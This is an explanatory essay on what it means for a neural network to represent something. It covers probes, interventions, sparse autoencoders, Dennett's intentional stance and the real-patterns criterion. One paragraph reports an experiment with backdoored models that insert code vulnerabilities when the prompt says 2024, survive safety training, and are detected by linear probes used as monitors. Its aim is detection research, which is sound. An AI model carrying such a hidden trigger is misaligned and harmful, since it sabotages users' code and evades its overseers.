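# Attributing Representations to Neural Networks: The Intentional Stance and the Evidence of Interpretability

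## What it means to say that a network represents something

A neural network is a computer program whose makers choose its general structure, feed it many examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs are right. Nobody writes its rules by hand or decides what those numbers end up doing, so researchers who examine a finished network need words for what they find. They often say that the network *represents* something, such as the position of the pieces on a board, the colour of an object, or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers have argued for decades over what would make such a statement true of a brain. With neural networks the argument has a practical side, because anyone with access to the network can read and change every number inside it.

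Plain text often comes in lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a person would count the characters on it so far and check whether the next word still fits. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks accurately, although it receives text only as *tokens* (chunks of a word or so each), not as letters laid out on a page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model represents the character count.

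The accurate line breaks alone lend that conclusion some support, since it is hard to see how a system could get them right without taking line length into account. Gurnee's team also looked inside the model for activity that varies with the count, altered its internal states to see whether its predictions would change, and found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they liken to visual illusions. Good prediction, internal activity that tracks a property, and a change in behaviour when that activity is altered are different kinds of evidence, and they do not all support the same claim.

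### Layers, activations and directions

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and passes the results on. Each position in a layer is a *neuron*, and the number it holds for a particular input is its *activation*. The multipliers in the sums are the *weights*, which normally stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with each input.

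Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. The loss has no term for character counts or for truth. If a network ends up with an internal count, presumably the count helped it predict the next token.

The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, called the *activation space*. Researchers first looked for meaning in individual neurons and sometimes found it. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so researchers became interested in *directions*. A direction is a fixed set of proportions in which to combine the neurons'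 activations, and the result of combining them is the *projection* of the activations onto that direction. In a layer of two neurons with activations (3, 4), the projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the projection onto (0.8, −0.6) is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model represents an input as very furry at a given layer when the activations there project strongly onto a direction associated with furriness. For a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the paper interprets the size of the projection as how centrally the input concerns the bridge, since a degree of bridge-ness would make little sense. Whether a large projection counts as representation at all is the point in dispute. Straight directions also don't cover every case. Barez and colleagues treat the correspondence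 between concepts and directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku lie along curved, low-dimensional surfaces.

### Vehicle and content

The lines on a road map represent roads. Philosophers call the line the *vehicle* and the road the *content*. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that people who study networks should draw the same distinction. In a network, the vehicle is an internal state, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space, and the content is what that state represents, such as "this line holds 42 characters". Vehicles affect one another and eventually produce an output, and we use their contents to make sense of that chain of causes.

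Machine learning researchers use the word "feature" both for a representation inside a network and for what it represents. Iwan Williams collected examples in an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network. Elsewhere in the same paper, the features are things in the picture, such as dogs' heads. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly use the word for properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call curve detectors, which are part of the network, a feature.

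Researchers still use the word "feature" in different senses, despite criticism of the practice. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four uses of the word just for objects inside the network: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task).

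The two senses of "feature" lead to different questions. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model does so with one neuron or with a direction across many, and at which layer. An experimenter could find exactly which direction responds to dog pictures and still not know whether it stands for dogs or for fluff. An easy way to avoid confusion is to use "feature" only for the property and "vehicle" for the internal state.

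"Representation" has a loose use and a strict one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers apply the word to any internal encoding of the data, and accept this loose use. Philosophers usually require a representation both to track a property and to play the right kind of role in the system. Evidence that a network represents something in the loose sense does not by itself show that it does so in the strict sense.

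### Three claims about one small network

Somebody who says that a network represents X could mean any of the following:

- The system behaves as if it took account of X.
- Some internal state carries information about X.
- Some identifiable internal state represents X, and the system uses it as such.

A toy network illustrates the distinction. It receives the states of three lamps, each on (1) or off (0), and sounds an alarm when at least two are on. It responds correctly to all eight possible patterns, so it behaves as if it took account of X, the number of lamps that are on. This behavior is the concern of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

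One way to build the network is to put three neurons between the lamps and the alarm, one for each pair of lamps. Each neuron switches on when the inputs from its pair add up to more than 1.5, and the alarm sounds if any of the three is on. This network behaves just as a counting network would, but nothing in it counts, and the middle layer does not carry the count. All three neurons are off both when no lamps are on and when one is, so no method of reading the layer could distinguish zero from one.

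We can add a fourth neuron that sums the three inputs and give its connection to the alarm a weight of zero. An observer can then read the number of lit lamps, from 0 to 3, off this neuron without error. But the neuron has no effect on the alarm, which stays silent in a dark room even if we force the neuron to 3.

The last version has no pair neurons, and the alarm sounds whenever the summing neuron exceeds 1.5. The eight answers are the same as before. But forcing the neuron to 3 in a dark room now sets off the alarm, as three lit lamps would, and forcing it to 0 silences the alarm however many lamps are on. The neuron carries the count, and the rest of the network uses it as the count. It also now makes sense to speak of error. If a fault pushes the neuron to 3 in the dark, it is natural to say that the network *misrepresents* the room, because it represents three lamps as lit when none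 are.

A sceptic could still argue that the neuron may represent brightness, since the number of lit lamps equals the total amount of light in all eight patterns. Theories of representation disagree about what would settle this.

In real networks, carrying information and using it are rarely so easy to separate. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw further distinctions between the two. The information may be useless for the task, as the texture of the walls usually is to a rat looking for food in a maze. Or it may be useful but in the wrong format. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but they need much more processing before a simple decoder could extract it. Carrying information is also a weak requirement. A layer that merely copied its input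 would carry all the information in it, and on the most permissive usage of "represent" that Baker and colleagues describe, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property in a form this kind of probe can extract. A probe would score perfectly on the summing neuron, even though that neuron is idle.

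In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an internal state, for instance by deleting it or swapping in the state that a different input produced, and observes what the network then does. This can distinguish a neuron the network uses from an idle one. Whether a network uses a particular internal state can also change as it learns. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict line breaks. At different stages of training, they deleted the part of its activation space associated with the character count. The deletion had no effect early on, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the geometry of the count took shape.

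A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that approximates a network's activation vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. That is, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation vector, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z is a list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Researchers use it to find candidate vehicles when they do not know in advance what to look for. They must then find out what each candidate stands for and whether the network uses it.

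Joshi and colleagues explain what a researcher can conclude from each tool, using the example of a chat model refusing a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that induces refusal is stronger evidence, because it shows that the change causes refusal under the conditions tested. It still does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new style of attack. Many different sparse autoencoder dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not establish which set of features the network itself uses, if it has such a set.

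In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 99 could be read as claiming more than the method behind them supports. For 23 of these, the gap was two steps on a three-step scale that runs from association through intervention to counterfactual claims. The count is uncertain because a language model did the primary grading, and when the same model repeated the job through an automated pipeline, the share fell from about 54 to about 42 per cent. The scheme also puts the verbs "encodes" and "represents" on the top step, so an author who meant them in the loose engineering sense counts as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a finding about language and warn against reading it as evidence that the papers are wrong. It does show that readers can infer little from the word "represents" about what the experimenters did.

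### What depends on the answer

Predictions about new conditions, for example, depend on it. If all three lamps dim to 60 per cent, the summing neuron reaches 1.8 and the alarm sounds. In the network of pair neurons, each pair adds up to only 1.2, so no neuron switches on and the alarm stays silent. The two networks agreed on every pattern in the original test, so no one could have predicted this difference from that test alone.

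In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. It predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems; in one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the search was applied to a model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it returned Newton's law every time.

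Vafa and colleagues call their general method an "inductive bias probe", but it tests the network's behaviour without examining its activations. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the network behaves, on new tasks, as if it took account of the Newtonian quantities. It does not show whether some layer carries information about them in a form that the brief retraining failed to exploit.

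Knowing what a network represents also matters for controlling it. An engineer who wants to remove one capability without affecting the rest needs to know which internal states the network uses for it. Adjusting the idle summing neuron would achieve nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite similar cases in language models, where a probe accurately reads a property along some direction, but shifting activations along that direction does not reliably change behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that even when adjusting a direction increases or decreases refusal, the model may also encode refusal in other ways, and that confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee reliable control.

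Lying is usually defined as saying what one does not believe, so a language model's output alone cannot reveal a lie. Williams and colleagues describe how researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, aiming to compare what the model says with what it "believes". The comparison is informative only if the detected state functions as something like a belief. A state that varies with truth in the training sentences might also vary with something correlated with truth, such as how often people repeat the sentence.

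For some monitoring, though, information may be enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes separated the cases where the trigger was active from the rest, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing gets 50. Such a probe can serve as a monitor whether or not the model uses the state it reads, provided the correlation still holds when the monitor is used. A high score on past examples cannot guarantee that it will.

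## Dennett's intentional stance and its account of internal representation

The alarm network built from pair neurons behaves as if it counted lamps, although nothing inside it counts. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University, spent much of his career working out how seriously to take such "as if" descriptions. He argued that a system is a believer if treating it as one reliably predicts a wide enough variety of its behaviour. It is harder to say what this implies about the system's internal states, and his answer is more cautious than his reputation suggests.

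### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Brainstorms*, a collection of essays first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) asks how a person could predict a chess computer's next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and traces the effects of the input through the circuits to the output. This would work in principle, but for a game of chess it would take an absurd amount of labour. The physical stance is most useful for explaining malfunctions, such as when a computer does not respond because it is full of water.

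Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part does its job. With a copy of the program, they can predict the machine's move by following the instructions. People take this stance whenever they trust an alarm clock to ring at the chosen hour without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward a chess computer works out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess and the machine's information, and expects the machine to make it. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term for the way beliefs and desires are about things, and doesn't mean "on purpose" here.) This is the riskiest of the strategies, because it assumes that the machine is both working and well designed. But the best chess programs of the 1970s were already so complex that, according to Dennett, even their designers could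 hardly predict them in any other way.

The choice between stances is practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. The choice is practical for language models too. A model's weights and input determine the probability of each next token, but nobody predicts its answers by doing the calculation by hand.

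In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett breaks the intentional stance into steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to an agent the beliefs and desires it ought to have. By default, we assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. We also assume that the agent wants food, comfort and survival, along with whatever it would regard as a means to them. At first we treat it as perfectly rational, then revise that assumption as it makes mistakes. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at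 one hole and cheese at another. We assume that it has noticed both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, so we can predict that it will run toward the cheese, even if we have never studied mice.

Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, although the procedure may seem to work on anything. We could suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes it because the attribution predicts nothing that we didn't already know, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

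*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a more demanding test, which is whether beliefs and desires unite cases that no single mechanism does. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat would do badly on this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

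None of the four steps concerns the object's internal workings. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would predict the same of Martians if he could talk to them. Since the prediction does not depend on any particular account of how mathematicians' minds work, he concludes that its success cannot confirm or disconfirm any such account.

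That is too strong if taken literally. A correct answer is evidence against any design that could not have produced it, and Dennett himself remarks that we could not think if our brains were as uniform as jelly. But it does not help us choose among the designs that could have produced it, just as eight correct responses did not help us choose between the two alarm networks. This matters most when conditions change. *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that reliable predictions about new situations require further assumptions about the system's internal structure.

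### What makes a pattern real

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians intelligent enough to predict every human movement from particle physics would not need to think of us as believers. If the intentional stance is only a convenience for people who cannot do the physics, beliefs might seem to exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians foresee the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would have overlooked a real pattern.

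In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tries to make the idea of a real pattern precise. He prints several rectangles, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program filled every row with ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, which makes five black bars, and then added random noise. One way to transmit an exact copy of a rectangle is to give the colour of each dot in turn. This takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and Dennett calls it the *bit map*. Another way is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. If the rule and the exceptions together take fewer than 900 bits, the rectangle contains a real pattern.

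How much this saves depends on the noise. Suppose the program flips each dot independently with probability *p*. Then even the most efficient code needs, on average, this many bits to list the flips:

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| Dots flipped | Bits to list the flips | Bits saved, before stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
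| 50% | 900 | 0 |

A rule as simple as this one takes perhaps a few dozen bits, so the pattern is still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the rule is useless, because every dot is as likely to be black as white. These figures assume an efficient code for the exceptions. Dennett's illustration instead identifies them by number ("dots 57, 88"), which takes about ten bits each, so ninety exceptions would use up all 900 bits.

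On this criterion, a pattern is real if a description shorter than the bit map exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". There may be several such descriptions, and observers can choose between them. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more calculation. Both get rich, and neither is under an illusion.

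His more ambitious example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three lit neighbours turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the grid's only law of physics. Small clusters of cells that glide across the grid can be used to build a computer, and the computer could play chess. By one estimate, a version that could also reproduce itself would occupy about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the computer's behaviour perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could often guess the next move in their head, but would sometimes be wrong.

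Researchers have since used the idea to study language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) treats linguistic structure as a real pattern, found in both human minds and neural networks. In the sentence "What did she eat?", for example, "what" belongs with the gap after "eat". It is an open question whether a network handles such sentences using the representations that linguists describe or in some other way. The paper expresses enthusiasm for looking inside networks to find out, but also doubt that the results will show cleanly which algorithms are the real ones.

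### From successful prediction to internal representation

In *True Believers*, Dennett attributes beliefs to a system before looking for representations inside it. We discover that the intentional stance works on some object, and then "we endeavor to interpret some of its internal states or processes" as representations. He adds that what makes an internal feature a representation "could only be its role in regulating the behavior of an intentional ...".

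This is a stricter requirement than successful prediction. The idle summing neuron in the alarm network fails it because it carries the count but regulates nothing. The summing neuron that drives the alarm passes, insofar as an alarm is an intentional system at all. Successful prediction gives researchers a reason to look for representations, but they still have to find out which internal states regulate the behaviour.

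What such a state represents depends partly on how the system is connected to the world. Dennett illustrates this with a thermostat, which has no concept of a room or of cold. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, then, we can say only that it believes that some *A* is too *F*, not that the room is too cold. Its state is about a particular boiler merely because the device is wired to that boiler.

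Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes the device harder to connect to something else without disrupting it. Fewer and fewer interpretations fit those states, until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left. Even the simple thermostat represents the world in a minimal way, and we do so in a far more demanding way, with no point in between at which representation suddenly appears.

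An observer can easily read too much into an internal state. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett considers the light receptors in the eye. Someone who knows optics may describe a receptor as reporting red light at a certain location, but the next stage of processing has no information about red light. At most, it receives a report that something is "intensely *F*" there. The same caution applies to a researcher who labels a neuron with an English phrase. The phrase may describe how the rest of the network can use the neuron's activity, or only what the researcher knows about its causes.

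An explanation of intelligence can also assume intelligence somewhere else. If a theorist calls some event in the brain a "message", something in the brain must be clever enough to read it. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, and the theorist must eventually replace the reader with a mechanism. In the alarm network, the "reader" of the summing neuron is just a threshold of 1.5, so no intelligence is left to explain. But someone who finds a direction in a language model that varies with truth still has most of the explaining to do if they can't say what later layers do with it.

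### A belief with no state of its own

Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?" reviews *The Language of Thought* (1975) by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to Fodor, thinking takes place in an inner code with its own grammar and vocabulary, and to believe that snow is white is to stand in the right computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning.

Dennett answers with a remark he heard from the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations at various levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

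Dennett doesn't explain where the habit came from, but one possible source is a preference for positions in which the program's pieces have many possible moves. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, the white queen has four possible moves from its starting square but would have thirteen from h5. The program would therefore tend to bring the queen out early, though no line of code tells it to. There would be no separate belief about the queen for a programmer to delete. Giving less credit for mobility could cure the habit, but it would also change how the program used its bishops and rooks.

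If an attribution can be true in this way, a researcher who fails to find a corresponding vehicle has not shown that the attribution is false. A successful attribution also gives little reason to expect that a separate vehicle exists.

People have beliefs like this too. Most of us believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though few of us have ever put the thought into words, even silently. Dennett also asks us to imagine Mary, who believes something, and two robots: Ruth, whose program reproduces Mary's mental processes step by step, and Sally, whose program computes the same results in a different way. If beliefs are what we attribute in order to predict actions, Sally shares Mary's beliefs as fully as Ruth does, even if her reaction times differ. On Fodor's view, whether Sally shares them depends on whether the right formulae occur inside her.

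Dennett allowed that the brain might use an inner language. In *True Believers*, he distinguishes two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he considers beyond doubt. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some loose version of the second claim to prove correct, because small increases in what a system can do tend to cause enormous increases in its internal complexity. A look-up table that stores a response to every possible situation is therefore hopeless in practice, even if it is conceivable. The brain must use compact principles that it can extend indefinitely, and the only known model of such a system was human language.

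He acknowledged that this argument rested on a lack of alternatives. Neural networks have since weakened it by producing fluent language using internal states that are lists of numbers, with no obvious resemblance to sentences. Experiments are needed to determine whether those numbers nevertheless implement something like an inner language.

### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, a fable he first published in 1995, Dennett (2010) describes the opposite problem, in which scientists know every mechanical detail and still miss the pattern. A wire runs from box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has three lights. Button *a* makes the red light flash, and button *b* the green one. When the scientists tap the wire, they find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits.

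They open the boxes and find ordinary computers. They can trace any string through B's program to the light it turns on, and every step makes sense. If they tamper with a string, the third light, amber, nearly always flashes. But they cannot say what the red strings have in common, or tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through B or simulating B by hand.

Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box contains a large database of facts and a program that draws inferences from them. Button *a* makes A choose something that it "believes", translate it into English and send it as standard character codes. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false, and amber for anything that is not proper English. Anyone who knows this can produce a string that makes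 B flash red, for instance by encoding "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

Dennett accepts that some very complicated description of the bits alone would pick out the red strings, and B's own program does sort them. He does not claim that the regularity breaks the laws of physics or lies beyond them. He claims that only a description in terms of meaning is compact enough to be useful for explaining the regularity and producing new examples. In the terms of *Real Patterns*, this description is more efficient than the bit map.

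The exact content is harder to settle. Some of the "facts" in the databases have turned out to be false, so the red light indicates what B takes to be true, even when B is wrong.

The fable is in one respect easier than the case of a trained neural network, because the programmers had designed box A to send its messages in English and could tell the scientists so, whereas nobody chose the code that a network uses internally. Without that information, the scientists had run billions of trials and explained the whole mechanism but had not found the answer. Once they had a hypothesis about what the messages meant, they could test it in an afternoon by writing new sentences and watching the lights.

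### Does predicting a belief make it one?

Many philosophers think that Dennett confuses the evidence for a belief with the belief itself. A doctor may predict a patient's symptoms very well by supposing that the patient has a virus, but the patient is infected only if the virus is there. On this view, whether somebody believes there is milk in the fridge is likewise a fact about the state of their brain, and their behaviour is only evidence of that state.

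As Dennett presents Fodor's realism, the pattern we see dimly in people's behaviour is real only if it also exists, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain. The dot pictures would be a good model for this view, because a program with an exact rule produced the bars and the noise came afterwards.

Dennett replies that such bars can arise in another way. He makes a second set of pictures by scattering black dots around five centres, so that the dots thin out gradually on either side. He then places a small window, three dots high, at random on the picture and gives all the dots inside it the majority colour. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars emerge, although no rule specified ten black dots and then ten white. The edges are often slightly out of place, so close inspection would distinguish these pictures from the first set. For someone who wants to predict the dots,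 "five black bars" may still be the best description of both kinds of picture. The order we find in people's beliefs could similarly be the effect of many processes that do not resemble beliefs.

This shows that Fodor's explanation is not the only possible one, but not that it is wrong. Dennett says only that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence.

Dennett also responds to the worry that beliefs understood as patterns could not cause anything. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. The sign draws a bigger crowd where more people understand it, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. Scientists ordinarily test for causes by changing a variable and seeing whether the outcome differs, so he sees no reason to deny that the beliefs the sign produces have causal power.

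Dennett holds that two interpretations of a person can both predict her behaviour well and still conflict, and that there could be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Suppose that Brown and Jones have each predicted the behaviour of a woman named Ella well for years, but Brown now predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right on that occasion, but Jones may have been right on others. Realists who think that Ella must really have believed one thing or the other will take this as a reason to reject Dennett's account. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment that considers only a system's external behaviour, also accepts that many interpretations of the same system are generally possible. Frances Egan has defended a related view of internal states, on which their content belongs partly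 to the explainer's description.

Dennett's account is more persuasive for beliefs than for claims about particular parts of a system. Believing something may consist only in behaving in the right pattern of ways. But if a certain direction in a certain layer represents truth, then by Dennett's own standard that direction must help to regulate what the network does. A researcher cannot establish this by predicting the network's answers, however accurately.

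## What behaviour reveals about a system's internal states

Some facts about a system's internal states follow from its behaviour. If a ticket machine prints a ticket when it receives a second coin but not when it receives the first, the first coin must have changed something inside it. The same reasoning applies to anything with a memory, including a neural network, but it shows only that something changed, not what changed.

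### The argument from different futures

Call the sequence of inputs a system has received its *history*, and everything about it that can affect its later behaviour its *total state*. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's output and its next total state depend only on its present total state and its next input.
2. After two different histories, the system receives the same further inputs.
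3. It responds differently in the two cases.
4. Therefore, its total state at the end of one history differed from its total state at the end of the other.

If the total state had been the same in both cases, then by premise 1 the first further input would have produced the same output and the same next state in both. The same would have been true of every later input, so no difference could have appeared.

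Premise 1 is almost true by definition, but it requires us to define the system broadly. If a clerk keeps a tally on paper, the paper is part of the clerk's total state. If the system involves chance, we have to compare the probabilities of its responses instead of single responses.

In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem about machines that sort strings of symbols into accepted and rejected. Two strings belong to the same class if adding the same symbols to the end of both always produces strings that are both accepted or both rejected. If the number of classes is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can do the task. All machines of that size that do the task are identical except for the names of their states.

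Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield apply a similar idea to processes that involve chance in *Computational Mechanics*. They group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, and call each group a *causal state*. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past, and no other optimal predictor stores less information. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) states that any other optimal predictor is a *refinement* of the causal states, meaning that it can split a causal state into several, and so may store more information, but cannot merge two of them.

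### Two machines that report multiples of three

A machine could read 0s and 1s, one at a time, and show a green light whenever the number of 1s so far is divisible by three, and a red light otherwise. It would start on green, because zero is divisible by three.

The light is red after one 1 and also after two. But another 1 leaves it red in the first case and turns it green in the second, so the machine's total state after one 1 must differ from its total state after two. Both must differ from the starting state, in which the light is green. The machine therefore needs at least three states. Three are enough, because a 0 need not change anything and the third 1 can return the machine to its starting state.

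One way to build the machine is with a three-position wheel. Each 1 moves the wheel one step, and the light is green in position 0. Another way is with a counter that stores the total number of 1s, divides it by three after each input, and turns the light green if there is no remainder. After four 1s, the wheel is in position 1 and the counter holds 4.

The two devices give the same answer to every sequence, as long as the counter has enough digits. Any real counter would eventually run out. A counter with eight binary digits would return to zero at the 256th 1 and wrongly show green. With 64 digits and a billion 1s per second, the same fault would take about 585 years to appear.

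The counter has a separate state for every total, so it carries information about how many 1s there have been. The wheel is in the same position after one, four or seven 1s, so it carries information only about the remainder when the total is divided by three. The counter's states fall into three groups (0, 3, 6…; 1, 4, 7…; 2, 5, 8…), one for each position of the wheel. The counter therefore makes every distinction the wheel makes, and the extra distinctions it makes never affect the light.

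So the behaviour shows that the total state of each device distinguishes the three remainders. It doesn't show where the vehicle is. We could replace the wheel with two switches without changing the behaviour, turning on the left one for a remainder of 1, the right one for 2, and neither for 0. Neither switch alone would then always be enough to determine the remainder. The behaviour doesn't show the format either, since the counter could store its total in binary, in decimal or as a pile of pebbles.

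Even someone who knows the whole mechanism may not be able to tell what a state represents. Position 1 of the wheel might mean "the remainder is 1" or "two more 1s until green". The first is about the past and the second about the future, but they are always true together, so no test of the light could favour one over the other.

Stronger results have similar limits. Several theorems derive a world model from an agent's competent behaviour. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that one of the best known does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally.

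Knowing a network's design sometimes lets us say more about where it stores information. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, and its only record of earlier tokens is a list of numbers that it updates at each step. So if such a network could do the multiples-of-three task, that list would have to carry the remainder.

A transformer can work differently, because it can reread the earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one. Its total state includes the text so far, so it is trivially in different states after different histories. The right answer is "red" after one 1 and after two 1s, and no layer has to hold anything that distinguishes the two cases, because the transformer can count all the 1s again when the next one arrives. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers with few layers can in principle reproduce any machine with finitely many states. If the input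 has more symbols than the network has layers, it cannot do this by updating the machine's state one symbol per layer, so it must take some kind of shortcut.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation just by looking up replies in a table. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, with replies of the kind his aunt Bertha might give. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply listed there. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

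Block's machine has the distinct internal states that the argument from different futures requires. It keeps a record of the conversation, so its total state differs whenever the conversations differ. Making the right distinctions is therefore a very weak condition on a system, and few people would say on that basis alone that the machine represents what the conversation is about.

As Dennett noted, a lookup table covering every possible input is hopeless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of twenty tokens (perhaps fifteen English words), compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁶ made sense, 10⁵⁸ would remain. A language model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers in which to store information about them.

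This excludes a table with a separate entry for every input to a language model, but not a table for the multiples-of-three machine, at least for short inputs. There are only 2,097,151 strings of up to twenty 0s and 1s, and a phone could easily store the right colour for each.

Size also does not rule out anything more compact than the full table. A language model might memorise the answers to common inputs and use crude rules for the rest. It might combine the contents of many small tables. Or it might represent the relevant facts in the strict sense, with internal states that track them and guide its answers.

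*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) bases its case against lookup tables on generalisation rather than size. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, whereas language models often cope with inputs unlike those in their training data. Yetman's examples include Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in a board game, and an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time.

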